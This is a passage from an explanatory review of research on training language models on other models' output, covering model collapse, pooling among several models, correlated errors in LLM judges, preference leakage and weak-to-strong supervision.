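Getting more varied material from one source helped far more. The student averaged 57.6% when a single source wrote several different solutions to each text question, and 66.5% when that source also wrote reversed versions of the questions, with reasoning in both directions. These datasets also contained more examples, so variety wasn't the only difference. Still, a developer may gain more by asking one source for different kinds of answers than by adding a second.

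Schaffelder and Gatt cite a 2024 pretraining study by Hao Chen and colleagues, which found that more diverse synthetic data improved the test scores of models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. But data can be more diverse without coming from more models, and Niklaus and colleagues compared SmolLM2 with Qwen 3 as single sources of pretraining data.

Tang and Yen came close to a matched design by using only questions that every source had answered correctly. The same approach would work for testing accuracy with sources from different model families. If the solutions were of similar length, any advantage of the mix would have to come from differences in how the sources reason. But this test would exclude questions that only some sources can answer, where one source could correct another's mistakes. A separate experiment would have to keep those questions and compare the mix with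 each source alone.

None of these experiments compares the mistakes of different students, so they can't show whether mixing makes errors less correlated. Suppose one student learns from source A and another from source B. Each misses 20 of 100 questions, and they miss 8 of the same ones, so their errors correlate at 0.25. Two other students both learn from a mix of A and B. Each misses 16 questions, and they miss 12 of the same ones, so their errors correlate at 0.70. In this example, training on the mix makes each student more accurate but increases the number of errors they share.

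## Experiments that repeat training on model output over generations

The single-round experiments ended once the students were trained, but a student's output can become training data for later models, for example when a developer collects web pages that chatbots wrote. The narrowing of output that Schaffelder and Gatt measured after one round could then build up into model collapse. Most research on collapse examines what goes wrong when one model learns from its own output, without data from any other model.

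### How repeated sampling loses rare cases

Suppose 1% of a large body of text describes a rare disease, and a model learns from a random sample of 100 passages. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the model can't write about the disease, and neither can any later model that learns only from its output. The sample could instead include two or three passages about the disease, but later samples may include fewer, and once there are none the loss is permanent. After ten rounds with 100 passages each, the chance that the disease has disappeared is more than 80%, even if every model reproduces its sample perfectly.

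Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a similar process on a Gaussian, or bell curve. They drew n numbers from a known curve and fitted a new curve to the numbers' average and variance. They then drew n numbers from the new curve, discarded the old ones and repeated the process 100 times. The curve became narrower and its center drifted from the original. Shumailov and colleagues had already proved that the variance eventually falls to zero.

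This happens even though each fitted variance is correct on average. Every round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. If the variance falls by half and then rises by half, three quarters of it remains. With 10 numbers per round, the variance typically shrinks by about 11% each time, and with 100 numbers by about 1%.

Sampling is one reason models degrade over generations of training on model output. Another is that a model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters. Generating text at a low temperature also makes rare phrasings rarer in the next model's training data.

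### Replacing old data or keeping it

Most early work assumed that each round's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this "replace" approach with an "accumulate" approach, which adds new output to the real data and all earlier output. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data was also synthetic.

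When new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, test loss rose from round to round and the stories became incoherent. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. Replacing the data with larger synthetic datasets each round, to match the size of the accumulated ones, only slowed the deterioration. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 sped it up.

Linear regression helps explain the difference. If each round replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, round i supplies about 1/i of the training data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². With purely synthetic datasets that grow each round, the contribution shrinks only as 1/i. The table shows the sum of these contributions, taking the error of a model trained once on real data as 1.

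| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | 100 | None |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Real data and all earlier output | 1.55 | 1.63 | π²/6, or 1.64 |

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photos of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender but still lost smaller details such as glasses. The test error also kept rising, though much more slowly than when they replaced the data.

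For the Gaussian, Kazdan and colleagues calculated how much variance survives if the data accumulate indefinitely:

expected variance → σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Here σ₀² is the original variance and n is the number of samples added per round. About 84% of the variance remains with 10 samples per round and 98% with 100, even though the share of real data falls toward zero. Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on a dataset of instructions and answers. The models collapsed under the replace regime but not the accumulate regime.

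Training on all accumulated data takes more compute each round, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise called accumulate-and-subsample. Developers keep all the data but train each new model on a random sample of fixed size. After nine rounds that each add as much model output as there was real data at the start, about a tenth of the sample will be real. Across five kinds of task, error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than when the data was replaced each round, and it usually leveled off.

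They also found that adding a little synthetic data to a small real dataset lowered the test loss, but when there was plenty of real data, adding any synthetic data raised it.

### What counts as collapse

The results from 2023 and 2024 mainly show what would happen if developers discarded their real data. *Position* (2026) calls the most catastrophic form of collapse often an artifact of the unrealistic replace regime, and treats subtler distortions of the data as a separate problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still considers collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that preventing collapse requires a non-negligible share of real data. That seems to conflict with the accumulate regime, where the real share approaches zero, but accumulated data also includes output from the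 earliest rounds, which has drifted very little.

Some researchers use "collapse" for a much milder effect, in which a model eventually stops improving but doesn't become useless. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), theorists have proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement as the dataset grows. Suppose real measurements average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and 0.1% of the training data comes from a model whose measurements average 90. As the developer collects more data, the average of the mixed data approaches 99.99 instead of 100. With a thousand measurements, this error of 0.01 is too small to notice because the typical sampling error is about 0.3. The bias doesn't matter as much as sampling error until there are around a million measurements.

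Deployed models don't show a steady loss of variety. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that newer models make more varied claims than older ones, though still less varied than the results of a web search. Developers changed many other things between versions, so this is not a clean test of collapse.

### Several models that learn from a common pool

Vu and colleagues studied models that train on each other's output as well as their own. In their setup, K companies each have a model, some private data and access to the same public data. Every round, all the models add output to a common pool. Each company then retrains on a mixture in which a share α comes from the latest pool and the rest from its original data. A second number, β, sets how much of that original data is private.

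They analyzed this with linear regression. Each company tries to estimate the same unknown numbers θ, which relate inputs x to outputs y through

y = x·θ + random noise

Each company finds the estimate that best fits its own mixture of data. The estimates then evolve according to

new estimates = P × (estimates from the original data) + Q × (previous estimates) + noise

P and Q are matrices that depend on α, β and which inputs each dataset covers. Q determines how much of one round's error carries over to the next. If repeated multiplication by Q shrinks any error toward zero, the effect of early errors on the models eventually fades.

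Suppose companies A and B both want to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. B has accurate private data on it, while A has none and starts at 0. There is no public data, and α is one half. A can learn about the quantity only from the pool, so its new estimate is the average of the two previous estimates. B's new estimate is halfway between that average and its own data.

| Round | A's estimate | B's estimate |
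|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

A learns something it couldn't have learned from its own data, without seeing B's private data. B becomes less accurate at first, then recovers because it keeps returning to real data. If α were 1, both companies would move to 5 in the first round and stay there, because they would have no further real data showing that the answer is 10.

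Vu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If every company's original data is sufficient to determine θ, the estimates are unbiased in every round. If some companies lack the necessary data, their bias still disappears over time if errors shrink to zero under repeated multiplication by Q, and the random error settles at a finite level. One sufficient condition for this shrinking is that α is below 1 and the generated inputs cover the same part of the input space as the original data. With only pooled data, the random error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for a single model under the replace regime.

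In a simulation with four companies, the models were more accurate with small to moderate values of α than with no exchange. The gain was larger when more of the original data was private, because the models had more to learn from each other.

In these theorems, "bias" comes from missing data, not misleading data, because the theory assumes that all the real data follows the same true θ apart from independent noise. If A's and B's data both put the quantity at 7, both companies would start at 7, the pool would average 7, and more rounds would never move them toward 10. The theorems therefore don't cover the shared misconceptions that a second source is supposed to correct.

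### Three small language models over 15 rounds

Vu and colleagues tested the theory on language models by fine-tuning three copies of OPT-350m, a Meta model with 350 million parameters. One copy was trained on a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions, one on grade-school math problems and one on grade-school science questions. A collection of books represented the shared public data. In each of 15 rounds, every copy trained for 100 steps on 12,500 examples, with α and β set to 0, 0.5 or 1.

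Without pooled data, one model had a loss of around 3 on another model's task, while the model that specialized in that task had a loss of around 2. When the models exchanged data, the first model's loss also fell to around 2, which lowered its perplexity from about 20 to about 7. The two science models helped each other most, as expected given how similar their questions were. With α at 0.5, the models' losses on each task became nearly the same, whatever the value of β.

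Part of the improvement may have come from the prompts rather than the text the models wrote. The models produced the pooled text by completing prompts from their private datasets, so the other models could have benefited from seeing real questions in an unfamiliar subject. Vu and colleagues also acknowledge that actual web data, unlike their pool, would contain new human writing in every round.

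The experiment measured how well the models predicted the answers in the test sets, but not which answers they got wrong, so it can't show whether their errors became more correlated.

### When having real data isn't enough

In that design, every model learns from every other, but real models learn from only some sources. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extended the theory to any pattern of connections. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. They call a source stable if it never changes, such as a collection of human text or a model that nobody retrains.

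They prove, under fairly general conditions, that a model collapses if and only if it belongs to a group of models cut off from every stable source, or learns directly or indirectly from such a group. A student trained only on a fixed source's output doesn't collapse, however many rounds pass. But a model with plenty of real data can still collapse if one of its sources belongs to an isolated group.

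In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. All four collapse. Real data doesn't protect the fourth model because some of its source's growing error still passes to it. If it takes 10% of its data from a source whose squared error grows by one unit per round, it inherits 0.1², or 1%, of that squared error. This adds one unit to its own squared error after 100 rounds and ten units after 1,000. If its squared sampling error is also one unit, its total squared error takes 100 rounds to double, so the collapse in the theorem may take a very long time to matter.

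In another example, several models learn from a model that never changes, and none of them collapses. If that model then starts learning from one of its students, the whole group collapses, including a member that also uses real data. A new source can therefore add instability as well as new information. To judge that risk, developers would need to know what their sources learned from, but few sources come with that information.

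A stable source can still be wrong, in which case its students won't degrade over time but will keep repeating its mistakes.

### Dividing the same data among more models

Another team tested directly whether having more models slows collapse. They took about 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text and divided them at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, so a single model received all the text, while each of 16 models received about 50,000 tokens. After training, the models continued passages, and the team pooled their continuations, divided them up again and used them to train the models for the next round. They ran the experiment with OPT-125m and with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

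Over ten rounds, the team measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text that they had kept out of training. The table summarizes the pattern for both kinds of model.

| Number of models | Early rounds | By the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest perplexity in the first round | Rising quickly |
| 2 | Low perplexity | Rising |
| 4 | Somewhat higher at first | Roughly level |
| 16 | Highest at first | Falling, close to the level of the four models |

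Using four models gave the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. A single model was best only in the first round, when all the text was real and having more of it helped. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and kept rising when the team extended the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds.

Dividing the data among several models helped more when the models were larger. With GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, a single model started with lower perplexity but deteriorated faster, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Giving models of the same size more data lowered the best number. The general pattern held when the team mixed human-written text into the training data, and when they sampled text at different temperatures instead of using beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation.

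To avoid the decline, the models had to have learned from different text. Using more models was not enough, since two identical models that each trained on all the data still declined. Reducing the amount of data did not explain the result either, because a single model deteriorated in much the same way when it trained on smaller amounts of its own output.

The team also trained one fresh copy of OPT-125m on the single model's output and another on the 16 models' output. The two copies reached similar perplexity. For a developer training a new student, this suggests that the larger group's text wasn't better training data in general, though it helped the models within the group, which had each seen only part of what the others knew.

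The team's explanation is that the value of data depends on who learns from it. They compare two distances:

distance from the data to the truth − distance from the model to the truth

Training on the data should help if the result is negative, which means the data is closer to the truth than the model is. If the result is positive, training should do harm, and more training should do more harm. Training a single model on its own output soon becomes harmful. A model trained on only a sixteenth of the original text has more to gain from the other models' output. The team presents this as a heuristic that leaves out the details of how training works.

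### What the two experiments can say about model families

Each experiment's main design used copies of one base model that differed only in their fine-tuning data, so the results are better evidence about dividing up data than about mixing model families such as Llama and Qwen. The second team came closest to testing such a mix when it paired OPT-125m with GPT-2. Each model had lower perplexity when paired with the other model than when paired with a copy of itself, even though all of them initially trained on the same real text. This is direct evidence that mixing families can slow collapse, but it comes from one pair of very small models.

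In other variations of the experiment, two models trained on different segments of text did better than two models that shared one segment, even in the first round. Two models also beat a single one from the start when each was trained and tested on its own collection of text, while the single model had to handle both collections. The single model's early advantage therefore came partly from dividing a fixed dataset among the models and testing them all on the same material. Companies with separate private data might be able to get better results in the tenth round without accepting worse ones in the first.

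Model size is a further limitation. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the source models in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, has more than a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium. The results with GPT-2 Medium suggest that larger models could benefit more from diversity, but a comparison between two small models is weak evidence about models that large. The team also used real text in each round to choose which version of a model to keep, which gave every group some protection that a developer with only synthetic data wouldn't have.

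Neither experiment tested the models for shared factual errors, which perplexity doesn't measure. To find out whether pooling makes errors more correlated, researchers would have to ask all the models the same questions after each round and compare their wrong answers.

### Why pooling slows collapse but makes models alike

A single model that always writes the most common phrasing removes every alternative in one round. If many models learn from small, separate samples, some will see a less common phrasing most often and use it, so it disappears more slowly. Suppose 40% of passages use phrasing B, and each model sees five random passages and then writes only in the phrasing it saw most often. About 32% of the models will choose B. If they pool their output and repeat the process, B's share falls to 19% in the next round and 5% in the one after.

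In the experiment with up to 16 models, larger groups covered a wider range, in that their perplexity on individual passages varied more. But the range narrowed in every group between the first round and the last.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, calculated how alike models become when they keep learning from each other. They describe each model's output by its average position in a space of features, and measure diversity as the variance of these positions across models. If all models give synthetic data the same weight λ relative to real data, the connections between them are symmetric, and each model matches its training mixture exactly, then once the models have settled,

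diversity of the outputs ≤ diversity of the real data / (1 + λμ)²

μ measures how well connected the models are. It is 0 if some of them are cut off from the rest, and 1 if each model learns equally from all of them. When μ = 1 and half the data is synthetic (λ = 1), diversity falls to a quarter of what the companies' real data would have produced. For example, if two models' real data sits at positions 0 and 10, and half of their training data comes from the pool, they settle at 2.5 and 7.5. With three quarters synthetic (λ = 3), diversity falls to a sixteenth.

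Real data therefore keeps the models somewhat different, but only if the data differs between companies. If they all use the same real data, the formula gives a diversity of zero. Weak connections between groups also preserve differences, but they make the groups learn from each other more slowly.

Wei and colleagues trained four image generators of different designs on different categories of a standard image collection, such as cats and deer for one model and dogs and frogs for another. In each round, every generator produced 10,000 images and trained on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. More synthetic data and denser connections between the generators generally made their output more alike, so different designs didn't prevent convergence. The exception was a set of generators that trained in isolation, whose output stayed very different. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the models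 becoming unstable, not to useful differences between them, so diversity between models can be a sign of damage.

The effect of convergence on errors depends on which mistakes disappear. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 facts wrong. All three make the same mistake on 5 facts, and each makes 15 mistakes that neither of the others makes. The correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.06, and the three models are equivalent to 2.7 independent votes. If they then pool their answers and each learns the most common answer to every question, the 45 individual mistakes disappear because two correct answers outnumber each wrong one, but the 5 shared mistakes remain.

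Pooling has raised each model's accuracy from 80% to 95%, the same accuracy a majority vote of the original three would have had. The three models now make identical errors, with a correlation of 1, so neither a vote among them nor another round of pooling can correct those errors.

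## Experiments that use other models to label and filter the data

A developer can use a second model to check the first model's answers rather than to write more answers for the dataset. This judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the student trains only on the accepted ones. The judge can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one, so filtering depends on independent errors as much as voting does.

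### What a filter leaves in the data

Suppose a source gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a judge misjudges 20% of the answers. If the judge's errors are independent of the source's, it accepts 4 of the 20 wrong answers and 64 of the 80 correct ones. About 6% of the 68 accepted answers are wrong.

Now suppose the judge learned many of the same misconceptions and accepts 60% of the source's errors. Those errors account for 12 of its 20 wrong verdicts, so it rejects only 8 correct answers. Of the 84 answers it accepts, about 14% are wrong.

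| Share of the source's errors that the judge accepts | Wrong answers kept | Correct answers kept | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| 60% | 12 | 72 | 14% |
| 100% | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The judge is 80% accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't reveal how well the filter works. The amount of data it keeps is misleading too, because the worse filters keep more. In general, if the source's error rate is e, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and a share t of correct ones,

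share wrong after filtering = ef / (ef + (1 − e)t)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the resulting rise in accuracy the verifier gain. In the example, it is 14 percentage points with independent errors and 6 when the judge accepts 60% of the source's errors. They measured the gain for 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on nine sets of problems. It was smallest when models checked their own answers, and usually larger with a judge from another family than with one from the same family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

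Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in meaning. The judge accepted more of a source's wrong answers when the source's solutions were more similar to the judge's own, even when the two models came from different families.

Besides shared blind spots, another possible reason that self-checking adds little is that the model repeats checks it made while solving the problem. Qwen3 models use phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

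Some filtering studies use one model family throughout. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), the sources, judges and student are all Qwen3 models, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli tested whether a panel of judges makes up for the blind spots of a single judge, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In three of the four tests, the judges classified how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses.

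The table shows the panel's effective number of votes and its majority-vote accuracy. The last column is the accuracy Kohli predicts for judges who have the same individual error patterns but vote independently.

| Test (1,000 items each) | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
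| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting on the three text-classification tests and 7 points short on RewardBench. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by a negligible 0.2 points. A panel can still be a reasonable choice when a developer lacks the labeled data needed to find out which judge is best.

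Kohli adjusts the prediction for each item's difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers would have been circular. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer scale. Some items may be hard for models in ways that people don't notice, so this result doesn't show why the judges err together.

Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Keeping only the unanimous verdicts would also discard two thirds of the data.

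Choosing judges from different families barely helped. On MNLI, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step had the same effect.

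Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, with one exception. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a simple majority on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labeled items closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI. Weighting them by how their errors correlate closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI, so Kohli excludes this method from the 11% figure as unstable.

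Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same text-classification items, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people in two ways. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, which breaks up any habits that particular annotators share. The correct label is also the majority view of those same people, so a model that disagrees with them counts as wrong even where they were almost evenly split. But the models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity isn't the main reason for their low total.

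In all four tests, the judges choose from two or three options. Kohli cautions that judges' errors may correlate differently when they assess open-ended writing or code.

### When agreement between models works

Panels do much better on problems where wrong answers rarely match. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then chose one using the most common answer among four models from different families. On AIME 2024, this method reached 57% accuracy, compared with 37% for a majority vote of the 12 solutions. That test has only 30 problems, but the method also gained 7 points on 674 olympiad problems. On GPQA's science questions, the gain was 3 points and not statistically significant.

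Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, which no method based on agreement can detect. If s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer, then for four models

rate of unanimous errors = P(all four wrong) × s⁴

For example, if all four are wrong on 10% of questions and s is 0.7, they will all agree on a wrong answer 2.4% of the time. If s is 0.3, that falls below 0.1%.

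| Test | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

A math answer can be almost any number, so models that get a problem wrong usually give different answers. On multiple-choice questions with ten or fewer options, they pick the same wrong answer more often. Some shared errors on GPQA had a more specific cause, such as every model giving a quantity in the default textbook unit when a different unit was required.

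When Liu fine-tuned students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on solutions that matched the other models' consensus, the students gained most of the improvement that true labels gave. Panels can therefore be useful for filtering despite Kohli's results, but a developer should expect more from them in math than in classification or science.

### Validating one judge with another

Researchers sometimes check a judge model by comparing its decisions with a second model's. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 to filter 4,413 synthetic records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and kept 2,871. On a sample of 100, GPT-6 Sol agreed with 91% of GLM-5.2's decisions, which the paper presents as support for this kind of filtering.

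The comparison shows that choosing the other judge would have changed few decisions, but it is much weaker evidence that the decisions were correct. Two judges would agree 91% of the time if each were 95% accurate and they erred independently, but also if each were only 80% accurate and they made the same mistake on 15.5% of the records.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read transcripts of math tutoring and classify why a student had gone wrong, for instance because of a careless slip or a misunderstood concept. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human labels. All three models tended to diagnose conceptual gaps where the human labelers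 didn't.

The human labels are an imperfect standard. Two people labeled just 100 transcripts, with difficult categories deliberately overrepresented, and their agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. Even so, a developer who saw only the agreement between the models would have judged the models' labels far more trustworthy than the comparison with people suggests.

### Judges favor models like themselves

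A judge that shares a source's misconceptions should rate that source too highly. Goel and colleagues tested this by having 39 models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in free text. Nine judges then marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the questions as multiple choice, and the researchers used those answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge.

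Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

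Judge models also favor their own family when comparing answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge pairs of answers. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared the support a family's answers got from its own judge with the support the same answers got from the other three judges. For each family, support from its own judge was higher, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

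Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable each answer was, the statistical effect of family shrank by 61%.

A bias of this size would only slightly change the mix of sources in a dataset. If a judge accepted 74% of its own family's answers and 66% of equally good answers from another family, an even mix would become 53% to 47%. In the same experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases, which is probably a more serious problem for a developer who uses these models as judges.

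### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a student trained on output from a source related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each source's answers. The sources then judged pairs of students on two sets of open-ended questions.

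The researchers' score measures how much better a student does when its own source is the judge, relative to its average across both judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so its score is 20%. The researchers then average the two students' scores.

| Sources and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
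|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was one of the sources and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. This may be because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, in which case using one to check the other's student wouldn't remove the bias.

Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the source, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

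| Relationship between judge and source | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When the source model had trained on the judge's output, the bias was nearly as large as when the judge itself was the source, and much larger than when the source was a sibling model. A developer who picks a judge from another company may therefore get little protection if one company's model trained on the other's answers.

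When Li and colleagues replaced some of a source's data with human answers or with answers from many other models, the bias fell roughly in line with that source's share of the data. They found no threshold below which the bias disappeared. The bias also fell, to 5.2%, when the sources only chose between pairs of existing answers instead of writing the student's training answers themselves. A model may therefore pass on fewer of its preferences when it judges answers than when it writes them.

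Style and formatting account for part of the bias. In a follow-up test with a newer Gemini judge, having another model rewrite the students' answers in a neutral style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems, and larger on writing and programming.

Preference leakage also makes it harder to compare single-source and multi-source training. If the judge model is related to the single source, it may score the single-source student higher because that student's style is similar to its own.

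### Giving independent judges more weight

Kuai and colleagues used their audit of shared errors to predict which models a judge would overrate. They measured how much a judge's precision, the share of its accepted answers that were correct, fell for particular models. It fell more for models whose errors were linked to the judge's own, with a correlation of about 0.5 on new multiple-choice questions and about 0.45 on math problems.

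They then gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. For judge m, the weight is proportional to

(accuracy of m)^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T)

R measures how closely the judge's errors are linked to the other judges' errors, and T measures how closely they are linked to the errors of the model being evaluated. The settings κ, η₁ and η₂ control how much each factor matters. If two judges are equally accurate, and the overlap terms add up to 0 for one and 0.5 for the other, their weights are 62% and 38%.

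Kuai and colleagues chose the settings on 500 labeled questions and tested them on another 500, with Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as judges.

| How the judges' votes count | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 84.7% | 13.0% |
| By accuracy | 88.1% | 10.9% |
| By accuracy and independence | 88.2% | 10.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Also weighting judges by their independence raised the share of correct verdicts by 0.1 points and lowered the share of wrong answers in the accepted set by another half a point. With only three judges, there may have been little independence to use, but developers have no strong reason from this result to choose the more complicated weights.

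### Strong students and weak supervisors

Besides filtering answers, a model can write the labels that another model, the student, trains on. Goel and colleagues studied this with labeling models smaller than the students. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on the correct answers for a task. These "weak supervisors" then labeled new examples, and three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on those labels. With 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, they did 180 training runs.

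The students started at an average accuracy of 75.1%. Their supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, yet training raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points. Training on the correct answers would have raised it by 11.2 points.

Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes had initially been less similar to their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. A student also has more to learn from a supervisor that is much more accurate. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35.

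To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got right and that a copy of the student trained on the correct answers got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge the student took from the supervisor. Some of it may be luck, since retraining a model changes some of its answers anyway, especially on tasks with few answer options.

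This is the most direct evidence that differences between real models help training, because the researchers measured how similar two language models' errors were before training, and then how much one learned from the other. The experiments that compared one source with several didn't measure whether the sources made different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues controlled their sources' mistakes, but used simulated sources.

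The evidence is correlational, because the researchers used existing models and tasks rather than changing how similar the models were. A task that suits the supervisor's training but not the student's, for example, could make their errors differ and also leave the student with more to learn. After the adjustment for accuracy, similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that showing causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which is an open problem. Each student also had only one supervisor, so the result supports choosing a source that differs from the student but only indirectly supports mixing sources that differ from each other.

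### Checks that don't share the source's errors

Running a program, comparing an answer with a key and checking a formal proof don't rely on a model's judgment. These checks can fail, but there is less reason to expect them to fail on the questions that mislead a model. In the opening example, a check that accepted 2% of wrong answers and 98% of correct ones would leave only 0.5% of the filtered data wrong.

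An answer key covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. The key itself may also be wrong.

Filtering code by running it is only as reliable as the tests, and models now write many of those tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests after seeing faulty code, the tests often repeated the fault, so the code passed. These tests caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. A developer can reduce this risk by having the model write the tests from the task description alone.

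Tests written by models have gaps even without this problem. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests by four models and found that the tests concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and error handling. About a fifth of the tests didn't run successfully, and 16% of those failures came from expecting the wrong result. Tests written by people also neglect unusual cases.

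*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written tests missed bugs in human-written code much more often than bugs in model-written code. The paper presents this as a serious flaw in the tests, but it matters less to a developer who only filters model-written code.

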